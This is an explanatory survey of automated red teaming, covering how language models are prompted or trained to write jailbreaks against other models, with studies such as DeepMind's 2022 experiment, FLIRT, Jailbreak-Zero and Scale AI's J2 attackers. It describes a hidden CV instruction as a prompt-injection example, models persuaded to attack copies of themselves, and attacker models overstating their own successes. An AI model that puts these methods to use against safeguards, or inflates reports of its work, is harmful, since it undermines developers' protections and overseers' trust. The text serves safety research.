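# Prompting capable language models to write jailbreaks, and the dual use of that ability

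## Jailbreaks, few-shot prompting and dual use

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its safety training or other safeguards should block. People write jailbreaks by hand, but a capable general-purpose model, given a few examples or a single instruction, can also write jailbreaks that work on another model. Developers use this ability to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, and anyone else with access to a comparable model can use it to exploit those weaknesses.

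### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a body of writing so large that it includes dangerous material. Refusal training then teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The standard version treats every request as either safe, so the model should comply in full, or unsafe, so it should decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, calls this approach brittle because it trains the model on when to refuse and much less on what makes an answer unsafe. The paper gives an example of two prompts that ask o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, for exactly the same technical details. o3 answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the slightly more suspicious one. One pair of prompts isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that wording can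 decide whether a model complies, even when the information requested is the same.

OpenAI switched to safe-completion training with GPT-5. One score between 0 and 1 rates an answer's safety, a second rates its helpfulness, and the model's reward is the product of the two, so a plainly unsafe answer gets zero reward however helpful it is. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training and found the new method safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on openly malicious ones.

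Jailbreaks still work despite such improvements. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested frontier models against widely accessible jailbreaks for cyberattack and weapons of mass destruction, the two areas where developers have put most effort into safeguards. Multiple models fell short of what FAR.AI regards as a minimal standard.

The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines a jailbreak as an attack in which a system's own user writes prompts to get round restrictions on the model's output. It gives two broad reasons why such attacks work. Some use inputs that safety training didn't cover but that the model can still handle. Others create a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, and a transferable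 attack also works on models other than the one it was developed on.

Good behaviour in ordinary use is weak evidence that a system will resist jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore has testers send a system unmodified harmful prompts as a baseline before attacking it. Two systems with similar baseline scores may differ substantially in how easily an attacker gets past their safeguards.

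### How prompt injection differs

A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or developer did not authorise. The text is often in a web page, file or email that the model processes for someone. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model does so. The favourable score is harmless in itself, but the model followed an instruction from the candidate, who had no authority to give it. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user wants an answer that the developer's restrictions forbid.

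People confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" where the writer meant "jailbreaking". But NIST also recognises direct prompt injection, in which the user types instructions that compete with those of the application's designer, and a single prompt can be both a direct prompt injection and a jailbreak.

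Prompt injection is possible because language models don't separate instructions from data. They predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a single run of text. Programmers learned to close a similar vulnerability in databases, but David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever close this one completely.

### Few-shot prompting

Few-shot prompting also works because of next-token prediction. A prompter puts a few examples in the model's input, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, gives a standard example. The input starts with an instruction to translate English to French, gives "sea otter" with its translation "loutre de mer", and ends with "cheese" and a blank, which the model should fill with "fromage". This is one-shot prompting because the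 input includes one example. Few-shot prompting uses several examples, and zero-shot prompting uses only the instruction.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, with no examples, with one example, and with as many as would fit in its context window, typically 10 to 100 (the few-shot condition). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% in the few-shot condition. Larger models often benefited more from examples. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it already met in training.

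*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats few-shot prompting as a form of pattern completion, and reports that later training on human feedback especially improves zero-shot performance. This helps explain why an experimenter can often give a recent model a task without examples.

Few-shot prompting can use harmful examples as well as harmless ones, so a capable model given several attack prompts can continue the list with a new one. DeepMind researchers used a similar approach in 2022 to generate test questions for a chatbot. The method requires no training run and no access to the model's weights. The examples go only to the attacker model, which writes the jailbreak, and not to the target model that the jailbreak is meant to work on. Few-shot or many-shot jailbreaking is a separate practice, despite the similar name. It fills the target model's input with examples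 of compliance so that the target continues the pattern.

### Attacker, target and judge

Red teaming means looking for a system's flaws by attacking it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes manual red teaming, in which people write the prompts, from automated red teaming, in which models or templates generate them. Many campaigns mix the two. Automated red teaming commonly runs as a loop between an attacker model, a target model and a judge.

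The attacker model receives a goal, usually a harmful request that the target would refuse if it were worded plainly, along with an instruction or some examples, and writes a prompt. The target model answers that prompt or refuses. The judge receives the original request and the target's response, and decides whether the response counts as harmful. It needs the original request because an attack can easily produce a fluent, willing answer to a different, harmless question. In many set-ups, the response and the verdict then go back to the attacker model, which revises the prompt, and the loop repeats until an attempt succeeds or the allowed attempts run out.

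NIST notes that this requires only the ability to send queries to each model, with no human to refine the prompts. A developer with a good enough judge can also use its verdicts as a reward to train a specialised attacker.

An attacker model may refuse to write jailbreaks because of its own refusal training. Developers can avoid that with a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training that they keep for internal or vetted use. Testing this version also shows what a user might obtain if the refusals failed altogether. Ahmad and colleagues describe a related practice at OpenAI, which sometimes gives red teamers early models without safety mitigations. This reveals the underlying risk but little about how the released product will behave, and the earliest versions are also harder to use. Outsiders seldom have access to a leading developer's helpful-only model, but they can remove the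 refusals from a model with public weights by training it further, which NIST lists among the attacks on generative AI.

### Attack success rate

Experiments with this loop usually report an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose an attacker model makes 36 attempts at each of 100 requests, and 72 of the 3,600 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 2%. The rate per request is 72% if the successes fall on 72 different requests, but 2% if they all fall on two requests.

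Probability theory gives a value between these extremes on the assumption that attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success, p. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a p = 2% chance of success and an attacker makes k = 36 independent attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.98^36, or about 48%. The attacker therefore has about a 52% chance of at least one success, even though a tester who tries only once would rarely see the jailbreak work.

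Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how the number of attempts can distort a comparison of success rates. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their own jailbreaking method and 31% for a rival on the same target. But the rival method got one answer per request, while their own could pick the most promising of 392. With that many tries, a 1% chance of success per attempt gives about a 98% chance of at least one success.

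Chouldechova and colleagues then tried plain repetition. They took 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues and sent them, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta. They sampled 50 answers per request with randomness set high, and the judge recorded at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original comparison had scored 88% with about as many tries, under a somewhat different judge. Many of the requests were mild, so the 83% is weak evidence of danger. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. The result does suggest that a good part of an attack's apparent skill may come from repetition, so an attacker model has to beat that baseline to show that it adds anything.

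Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can err in either direction. Requests also differ in difficulty. If half of them have a 4% chance per attempt and the other half have none, the average is still 2%, but 36 attempts will succeed on only about 38% of requests instead of the 52% the formula gives. Chouldechova and colleagues found that success probabilities do vary from request to request. Attempts by the same attacker model also tend to resemble one another. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) notes that automated red teamers often repeat known strategies, so the thirtieth attempt may well fail for the same reason as the first. Feedback can have the opposite effect, because an attacker model that receives the target's last answer can revise its prompt, and its chances may rise over successive attempts. It is therefore better to count successes per request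 directly, and to state how many attempts each request got, than to extrapolate from p.

The judge brings in errors of its own. Write α for the true success rate. The rate that the judge records will on average be

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)),

where the true positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and the false positive rate is the share of failures that it wrongly passes as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both yield to exactly half of all attacks, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The recorded rates come out at 60% and 46%, because the judge's mistakes on one system are mostly false alarms and on the other mostly misses. Repetition makes false alarms worse. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts would, by the same formula as before, credit an attacker with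 a success on about 30% of requests after 36 attempts that all failed.

### Dual use

Something is dual-use if it can serve both protective and harmful ends. In language-model safety, the term usually describes requests. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a benchmark for such cases, applies it to prompts where the same underlying capability may support legitimate or harmful goals. Biology and cybersecurity are the standard examples. Developers have some room for compromise in these fields because, as Yuan and colleagues argue, a model can often answer at a high level and leave out the detail that would make the answer dangerous.

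Jailbreaks leave much less room than a topic like virology for an answer that is useful but harmless. A student can learn from a general account of how a virus spreads, but a developer can't test a safeguard with a vague jailbreak. The developer needs a prompt that actually defeats the safeguard, which is also what a malicious user needs. Measuring resistance to jailbreaks raises the same problem, and MLCommons describes its benchmark as "inherently dual-use". OpenAI lists this difficulty among the limits of red teaming. It says that exposing a jailbreak that is not yet widely known could speed up misuse, and that this calls for strict access rules and responsible disclosure.

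The ability to write jailbreaks is also hard to remove from a model. A developer can try to keep specialised facts, in virology for example, out of the training data, but writing a jailbreak draws on the ordinary skills of arguing persuasively, working out from a refusal what went wrong, and planning a few steps ahead in a conversation. A model without these skills would be a poor assistant for drafting a letter or preparing a negotiation. OpenAI's experience partly supports this link between writing jailbreaks and general ability. It found that more capable models improved automated red teaming because they were better at thinking up goals for an attacker, judging success, and telling whether a new attack differed from earlier ones. However, in the set-up it describes, a separately trained model wrote the attacks, so the finding supports the link more directly for these surrounding tasks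 than for writing the attacks.

A developer could instead leave the ability in place and train the model to refuse requests for jailbreaks. Security testers word their requests much like everyone else, so the model would refuse them too. The refusals would also depend on safety training, which is what jailbreaks get past.

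## The 2022 DeepMind experiment with example-prompted questions

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the practice of giving a language model some attacks that worked and having it write more. Until then, developers had relied mainly on people to write test questions, which was expensive and limited their number. The DeepMind team had a language model write half a million questions for a chatbot and used a smaller model to pick out the chatbot's offensive replies.

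### The chatbot and its judge

The target was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher. Gopher is a 280-billion-parameter model trained to predict text, mostly from the internet. A hand-written passage placed before each conversation made it behave as a chatbot. The questions that drew offensive replies were not jailbreaks in the strict sense, because the model had no refusal training and little besides the opening passage discouraged such replies.

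The attacker model was also Gopher, with a different prompt. Perez and colleagues counted this as an advantage for a developer's own testers, because an attacker that shares the target's training data may, for instance, generate a question about a person whose email address the target has memorised.

The judge was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher that DeepMind fine-tuned on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, a collection of conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots. It estimated the probability r that each reply was offensive. Its verdicts matched the dataset's labels 84.5% of the time. The success rate in this experiment is the share of questions whose reply the judge marked as offensive. There is no rate per request because the attacker had no list of harmful requests.

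### Four ways to write the questions

In the zero-shot method, the team gave Gopher one line announcing a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. They sampled until they had 500,000 different questions.

For the few-shot method, they added five of those questions to the prompt as examples and let Gopher continue the longer list. They drew the examples at random, with a probability proportional to

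e^(r/T),

where r is the judge's score for the reply that the question had drawn and T is a "temperature" that they set to 0.1. With that setting, a question whose reply scored 1 had about 22,000 times (e^10) the chance of a question whose reply scored 0. Successes made up less than 4% of the pool, but with such odds nearly all the examples came from them. At T = 1 the ratio is only 2.7, and most examples would be failures. Nobody had to write an example by hand, because the attacker's own earlier questions supplied them.

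The other two methods changed the attacker's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the team trained Gopher on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies, going through the data only once to keep the questions varied. In reinforcement learning, they started from the fine-tuned model and gave it a reward of −log(1 − r), which increases with r, the judge's estimated probability that the reply is offensive. A model trained on that reward alone tends to repeat a single successful question, so they added a penalty, weighted by α, for moving away from the starting model. A lower α lets the attacker move further from that model to increase its reward.

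### Offensive replies and variety

To compare the methods, Perez and colleagues took 2,598 questions from each, the same number as in the human-written dataset. They measured variety mainly with Self-BLEU, which scores how much each question repeats word sequences from the others, so a lower score means more variety.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Questions themselves offensive |
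|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 2.3% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 7.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 19.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 18.9% |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 35.6% |

The judge flagged 18,444 replies to the 500,000 zero-shot questions as offensive. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, about 5,000 of the 18,444 would be false alarms. The team advised testers with an unreliable classifier to treat its hits as candidates for a further check.

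Five examples in the prompt doubled the success rate with almost no loss of variety. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate much further but made the questions less varied. At α = 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the same word, because the attacker had settled on variations of one hypothetical question. At α = 0.4, its questions were about as effective and as varied as those from paid humans, though the humans' questions were far more often offensive in themselves. The attacker and the humans also found different failures. Of the 100 phrases that most reliably marked an offensive reply, 37 never occurred in the human dataset.

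The team could redirect the search by changing the prompt and the check on the replies. When they asked for questions about phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained a phone number, and some were real personal numbers. Hand-written examples helped when a one-line prompt didn't guide the model well. To find groups of people that the chatbot disparaged, the team wrote out 31 groups and adapted 20 question templates from the human dataset. Gopher extended these to 10,000 groups and 100,000 templates. Some of the groups, such as gnomes, were useless, so people still had to review the output.

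Perez and colleagues also recognised that outsiders could use the method to attack commercial models. An outsider needs only one attack to work, while a developer has to guard against all of them. The researchers listed the developer's advantages as unlimited queries, access to the weights and training data, and above all the chance to find and fix failures before release.

### Why past success narrows the search

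Questions that draw offensive replies tend to fall into families. When the team grouped the roughly 18,000 zero-shot successes by wording, they found families such as questions inviting the chatbot to imagine acting without consequences. A model prompted with five examples from such families will probably write a similar question, which raises the success rate because that kind of question has worked before. It also becomes less likely to write questions unlike the examples, including ones that might have exposed a different failure.

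This narrowing was slight in the 2022 experiment, probably because of how the examples were chosen. Each prompt used a new random sample from thousands of successful questions, and the newly generated questions were never added to the pool. When the team lowered T from 1 to 0.001 with a 7-billion-parameter attacker, Self-BLEU hardly moved (33.1 to 33.7), although offensive replies rose from 5.4% to 13.4%. The share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 6.8% to 36.1%. The questions therefore became more alike in tone, which Self-BLEU can't detect because it measures word overlap.

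*No Offense Taken* (2023) reused the design, including the five examples and the temperature of 0.1. A team at Amazon made a more consequential change by adding each new success to the prompt as it was found.

### FLIRT and the feedback loop

*FLIRT*, or "Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming" (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), replaced the large pool of questions with a short list of examples that changes as the attack proceeds. People write a handful of seed prompts, and the attacker model writes a similar new one. The target responds, and a classifier checks the response. If the attack succeeds, the new prompt may replace one of the examples, under one of four rules; otherwise, the list stays the same.

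The simplest rule treats the list as a queue, adding the newest successful prompt and dropping the oldest example. The human seeds soon disappear, and the attack can drift from its original aim. A "last in, first out" (LIFO) rule only ever changes one place in the list, so most of the seeds stay. A scoring rule replaces the weakest example whenever the classifier gives the new prompt a higher score. The fourth rule, scoring-LIFO, changes only the last place, and normally only when the new prompt raises the list's score.

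The attacker was GPT-Neo, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters, and the main targets were versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Each run lasted 1,000 rounds, and the success rate is the share of prompts whose image a classifier flagged as unsafe. On the standard version, the success rate was 85.2% with the scoring rule and 33.6% with the 2022 few-shot method. But only 57.1% of the prompts written with the scoring rule were unique, compared with 97.8% for the older method. Mehrabi and colleagues explain that the attacker finds a prompt that works and then keeps repeating it or close variants of it.

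A method can therefore have a high success rate but find few different attacks. Against a version of Stable Diffusion with medium safety settings, the scoring rule succeeded 90.8% of the time, but only 30.8% of its prompts were unique. If that figure counts distinct prompts, 1,000 rounds produced at most 308 different attacks that worked. Scoring-LIFO succeeded only 56.3% of the time, but 95.1% of its prompts were unique, so on the same reading it found at least 514. A developer looking for faults to fix would do better with Scoring-LIFO, despite its lower success rate.

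FLIRT also worked on text. With GPT-Neo as the target and a toxicity classifier as the judge, 52.4% of scoring-LIFO's prompts drew toxic output, compared with 9.9% for the 2022 method. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older method, which had only 1,000 zero-shot prompts to draw its examples from instead of half a million. Mehrabi and colleagues note that no choice of temperature can help when the pool contains no good attacks. This is a real weakness of the method, but a smaller pool is more likely to expose it.

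They could buy back some variety by choosing the list of examples that maximises

λ₁ × effectiveness + λ₂ × diversity,

where diversity is the average dissimilarity between pairs of examples. As they raised λ₂, the prompts became more varied and fewer of them succeeded.

Amazon later used the loop to test its Nova models. According to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), the company's testers found the seed prompts by hand, then used an adapted version of FLIRT to generate more, with each round building on the prompts that had succeeded in the last. The testers also used it to look for harmless requests that the models wrongly refused.

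### The same trade-off in trained attackers

Training an attacker on its successes produces the same tension between diversity and effectiveness as showing them to it in a prompt. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) observed that earlier methods typically achieved one or the other, but not both. To address this, they rewarded the attacker for prompts that differed from its past attempts.

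Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, studied training without such a reward. A 14-billion-parameter attacker, rewarded only for success, trained against a smaller model that was learning to refuse. At each checkpoint the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava measured how much the attacks on the same request differed in meaning. After 24 updates, this spread was 63%, 61% and 63% of the untrained attacker's in the three runs. The first-attempt success rate against a frozen copy of the target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points.

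The decline was uneven. In two of the three runs, the spread first grew to 1.4 and 1.7 times its starting value, and in all three it took at least ten updates to fall below three quarters of its starting value. An early check could therefore have missed the problem. Tava decided when to stop after seeing intermediate results, so the stated confidence intervals are probably too favourable, though the three runs agree closely.

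Adding a term for diversity doesn't always work either. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), such a term slightly reduced one attacker's success on the kinds of request it had trained on, but improved its variety and its success on other kinds. Training collapsed when the researchers combined the term with the settings that had worked best without it, and they could not explain why.

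### Jailbreak-Zero and the case against examples

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University (2026) argue in *Jailbreak-Zero* that "example-based" red teaming scales poorly and lacks validity. They are criticizing evaluation against a fixed list of harmful requests, such as the 200 in the benchmark HarmBench, not the use of examples in the attacker's prompt. No list covers every risk, and extending one takes a lot of work whenever the rules on harmful content change. Developers may also train a model on the listed requests, which can teach it to refuse those without making it any safer in general.

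They propose to start from written policies instead. The attacker receives the description of a whole category of harm, and any answer that violates the policy counts as a success. For their tests they took the 14 categories of Llama Guard, Meta's safeguard classifier. They score an attacker on three objectives besides its success rate:

- Coverage is the share of policies for which more than a tenth of the attacker's prompts succeed, after the removal of near-copies.
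- Diversity is the average number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy.
- Fidelity is a measure of how closely the prompts resemble what real users type.

The 2022 experiment was already close to this design on the first of their three complaints. It also had no list of requests and used a classifier for a broad class of harm to decide what counted. Much of the validity of each design depends on its classifier.

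The method gives an attacker model, usually Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, an instruction and a description of the harm, but no example attacks or list of human-devised strategies. The model writes a thousand or more prompts in parallel instead of refining one prompt step by step. Smaller models stand in for the target, a judge scores their answers, and only the best prompts go forward.

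Hu and colleagues first tested their method on the kind of fixed list they criticise, because earlier methods report their results that way. For each of HarmBench's 200 requests, they generated 1,000 prompts and sent the best 30 to the target. A request counted as broken if any of the 30 worked. They broke 99.5% of the requests on GPT-4o and 96.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best rival results they list are 97.5% and 91.2%, each from a different method.

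The team also ran a fairer comparison, in which PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, two methods that refine prompts step by step, used the same attacker model and number of attacker queries as Jailbreak-Zero. PAIR's result on Claude 3.5 rose from 3% to 28%, so a good part of the original gap had come from the attacker model and the number of queries. Jailbreak-Zero still led on Claude 3.5, with 92% against 37.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo. On GPT-4o the margin was smaller, 98% against 91%.

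Both of those targets date from 2024. On newer models, Hu and colleagues' attacks succeeded less often. They worked for 56.5% of the requests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and on GPT-5 for 14% with minimal reasoning and 23% with low reasoning. None worked on GPT-5 with medium reasoning, because the service rejected most of the prompts with an error message before the model answered. Hu and colleagues suspect a separate layer of defence, which they left for later work to investigate. The near-perfect scores are evidence about undefended or older models and shouldn't be assumed to hold for current products.

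The policy-based tests, which targeted the small model Llama 3.1 8B, show trade-offs among success, variety and realism. Success here is the average share of the attacker's prompts that drew an unsafe answer all five times they were tried.

| Attacker | Coverage | Success | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 64.3% | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Instruction, half the prompts also shown a past success to avoid | 57.1% | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
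| Fine-tuned on successes | 92.9% | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Fine-tuned on successes without near-duplicates | 85.9% | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| The same, with extra training on user-like wording | 85.9% | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Fine-tuning on a plain sample of successes more than doubled the success rate but reduced the number of topics, much as supervised fine-tuning had done in 2022. Removing similar successes from the training data then nearly doubled the number of topics and lowered the success rate by less than four points. The version in the last row beat the untrained attacker on all four measures but was the best only on fidelity, so a tester still has to choose which measure to prioritize. Hu and colleagues suggest favouring coverage for finding risks, diversity for producing safety training data, and fidelity for estimating how often real users would get a harmful answer. They set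 the thresholds behind these measures by hand and tried only one set of policies, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the changes.

### Whether the attacker still needs examples

A tester no longer has to show a current model an example attack to get a working one. Gopher and GPT-Neo had learned only to continue text, but Gemma 3 can follow a description. Hu and colleagues found that switching to PAIR's instruction made little difference, but changing the attacker model made a large one. Vicuna 13B, an older and smaller model, reached 30.5% on Claude 3.5, compared with 96.0% for Gemma 3.

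Successful attacks remain useful after the first round, when the tester wants more attacks or different ones. Jailbreak-Zero uses them as training data, and one of its options puts a successful attack in the attacker's prompt and asks it to choose another topic. This option reverses the 2022 use of examples and has the opposite effect, increasing variety and lowering the success rate.

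## Scale AI's 2025 test of refusal-trained models as attackers

Gopher and GPT-Neo had no refusal training to discourage them from writing attacks on request, but the leading commercial models of 2024 usually declined to help attack another model. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) tested what such models can do once they stop declining. A human red teamer at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, first got several refusal-trained models to agree to help. The models then planned and carried out attacks on their own. The paper calls these models J2 attackers.

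All the models behind the results below date from 2024. The success rates describe products that their developers have since replaced.

### Ability and willingness

A model will write a working jailbreak on request only if it has the ability and doesn't refuse. Refusal training makes the model more likely to refuse but leaves the general skills it would need largely intact.

A preliminary test by Kritz and colleagues shows that a model's willingness to write jailbreaks and its ability to write them can differ. Five models attacked GPT-4o on the first 50 of HarmBench's 200 standard harmful requests. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were willing and succeeded on almost all 50. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, succeeded on at most 20%. GPT-4o took part readily but wrote poor attacks. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the time, and even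 when it agreed, it often went back to refusing a turn or two later.

The two versions of Sonnet came out four months apart and probably had similar skills, but the newer one complied and was a leading attacker, while the June version was nearly useless. A later release therefore isn't necessarily harder to turn into an attacker. Nobody measured how well the June version would have attacked if it had kept complying, so we can only infer its ability from the newer version's.

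GPT-4o's failure is harder to interpret, because a model that seems to cooperate may have a low success rate due to a lack of skill, bad instructions or a disguised refusal. Kritz and colleagues concede that their instructions may not have suited GPT-4o. *ATTCK-R* (2026) reports that most of the instruction-tuned models tested as attackers refused the role, some of them by filling in the required plan without ever writing a genuine attack.

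Willingness to attack also varies between model families, and size doesn't explain the difference. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trained each model to play both attacker and defender. Llama 3.1 8B refused to attack 25% of the time, while Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters refused less than 0.11% of the time.

In the J2 experiment, two refusal-trained models could still defeat GPT-4o's safeguards on nearly every request. The experiment can't show whether refusal training reduced the models' ability at all, because it had no helpful-only versions of the same models for comparison.

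### How the attacks ran

The team wrote nine attack strategies based on its own red-teaming experience. Some were detailed, and one left the choice of approach to the model. The attacker received one strategy for each harmful request. In each cycle, it planned an approach, held a conversation with the target, and reviewed the result along with a judge's verdict.

If the attempt failed, another cycle began with the same strategy. The earlier plans, conversations and verdicts stayed in the attacker's context so it could work out what had gone wrong. After ten failed cycles, the program cleared this record and gave the attacker the next strategy. Results were worse when the team offered all nine strategies at once and let the attacker choose.

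Gemini did best with conversations of three turns and Sonnet with six. In longer conversations, both tended to drift from the goal and discuss something else with the target. The attackers also sometimes refused after agreeing to help, most often while planning the first attempt, although the workflow could usually get them to resume. An attacker model similarly refused three times in *ADVERSA* (2026), always in conversations with Gemini. The target's refusals may have triggered what remained of the attacker's safety training, but the cause is not established.

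Kritz and colleagues first had the attackers judge their own attacks. The attackers overcounted their successes, often including answers that looked alarming but contained nothing harmful. The researchers then used GPT-4o as the judge inside the loop and a second judge to check its verdicts. The attacker never saw the second judge's instructions or decisions, which made it harder to score a success by satisfying the judge without jailbreaking the target. An attack counted only if it passed the first judge and scored 5 out of 5 with the second.

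This is stricter than using a single judge but still imperfect, because when GPT-4o was the target, it also graded its own answers inside the loop. A later version of the paper added reasoning models as attackers and used OpenAI's o3 instead of GPT-4o for the final verdict, because o3 agreed better with people.

### Success rates and baselines

The main experiment used all 200 requests. The success rate is the share of requests for which the attacker found at least one jailbreak.

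| Attacker | Target: GPT-4o | Target: Gemini 1.5 Pro | Target: Llama 3.1 405B | Target: Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93.0% | 91.0% | 96.5% | 24.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.0% | 81.5% | 93.5% | 14.5% |
| Either of the two | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% | 29.5% |

The paper's abstract and conclusion swap the GPT-4o figures, giving 93.0% for Sonnet and 91.0% for Gemini. The introduction and the comparison with human red teamers match the results table, so the swapped figures are probably wrong. The two figures differ by four requests.

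Using two attackers helped even against Sonnet, the most resistant target. Gemini jailbroke Sonnet on 48 of the 200 requests, and Sonnet jailbroke a copy of itself on 29. Together they succeeded on 59, so Sonnet found 11 that Gemini missed. A developer who tests with only one attacker model can miss failures that a second would find.

Human red teamers reached 98.0% on GPT-4o, using a procedure that the Scale AI team repeated for this comparison. The best algorithmic method, which sends very many variations of a prompt, had scored 88.7%, and the step-by-step method PAIR had scored 39.0%.

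The lead of about four points over the best algorithm is too small to mean much. Kritz and colleagues took the algorithms' scores from other papers, and the best algorithm's score covered only 159 of the 200 requests. Judging methods also differ between studies. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming studies and found six approaches to deciding what counts as harmful. The lead over PAIR is much wider, but Jailbreak-Zero's later comparison showed how much PAIR's results depend on the attacker model and the number of queries.

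Against Sonnet, four automated methods, including PAIR, scored 6.5% or less, but four others did better than the J2 attackers, with reported rates from 39.5% to 91.2%. Some of those figures may come from the June version of Sonnet, which may be easier or harder to break, and the table doesn't distinguish between versions. Gemini as a J2 attacker also did worse than the best algorithm and humans against a small model that other researchers had fine-tuned from Llama 3 8B to resist attacks. It succeeded on 32.5% of requests, compared with 83.3% for the algorithm and 51.7% for humans. A system that withstands a J2 attacker may still be easy to break by other means, so developers can't substitute a J2 test for other tests.

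### What the repeated rounds added

First attempts mostly failed. In the preliminary test, most attackers needed at least six cycles per strategy to be useful, and further cycles brought smaller gains. Kritz and colleagues attribute the improvement to in-context learning, in which the attacker learns from the failures in its context.

Some of the gain must come from having more tries. With nine strategies and ten cycles each, an attacker could hold up to 90 conversations about one request. If each had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be

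1 − 0.97^90 ≈ 94%,

which is about what Gemini achieved against GPT-4o. Its true chance per conversation was surely uneven, but a rate of 93% per request is compatible with an attacker that fails nearly every time.

Repetition can't be the whole explanation either. Haiku had the same ten cycles per strategy and never got beyond 20%, so the quality of the attempts mattered. The preliminary test showed that more cycles help, but it didn't compare ten cycles with a memory of past failures to ten fresh attempts by the same attacker. It therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from learning.

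### Attacking a copy of itself

The attacker and the target can be the same model. A copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro that was willing to attack broke the safeguards of an ordinary copy on 91.0% of requests. Scale AI describes this as a new failure mode. Breaking a model's refusals on every harmful topic is difficult, but an adversary can focus on breaking its refusal to help with jailbreaks, then use the model to break the refusals on other topics. Scale AI kept its prompts private.

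The advantage is partly one of cost. Suppose that writing a jailbreak by hand takes an effort of d for each harmful request, that making a model willing to attack takes b once, and that running the automated attack takes c per request. For m requests, the indirect route is cheaper if

b + mc < md, or m > b/(d − c),

provided that c is less than d. A large b can still be worthwhile if the adversary has many requests. The breach also carried over between developers: the red teamer's work on Sonnet turned other models into attackers without any changes, so one payment of b bought several attackers.

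A willing attacker's success depends on the target. It got Gemini to comply with 182 of the 200 requests, but Sonnet with only 29. Sonnet's ordinary refusals held up well against a copy of Sonnet that was trying to defeat them. Kritz and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's safety training may explain this resistance, but they didn't test the explanation.

The table shows no evidence that a model is especially good at attacking itself, even though it shares the target's training. Gemini was a better attacker than Sonnet against all four targets, and its lead was 9.5 percentage points both when the target was Gemini and when it was Sonnet. If each model had a special advantage against its own copy, Gemini's lead should have been larger when the target was Gemini. Two models are too few to rule out a small effect, but the danger of self-attack seems to lie in its convenience, since anyone with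 access to the target already has an equally capable attacker.

### What could make the inference fail

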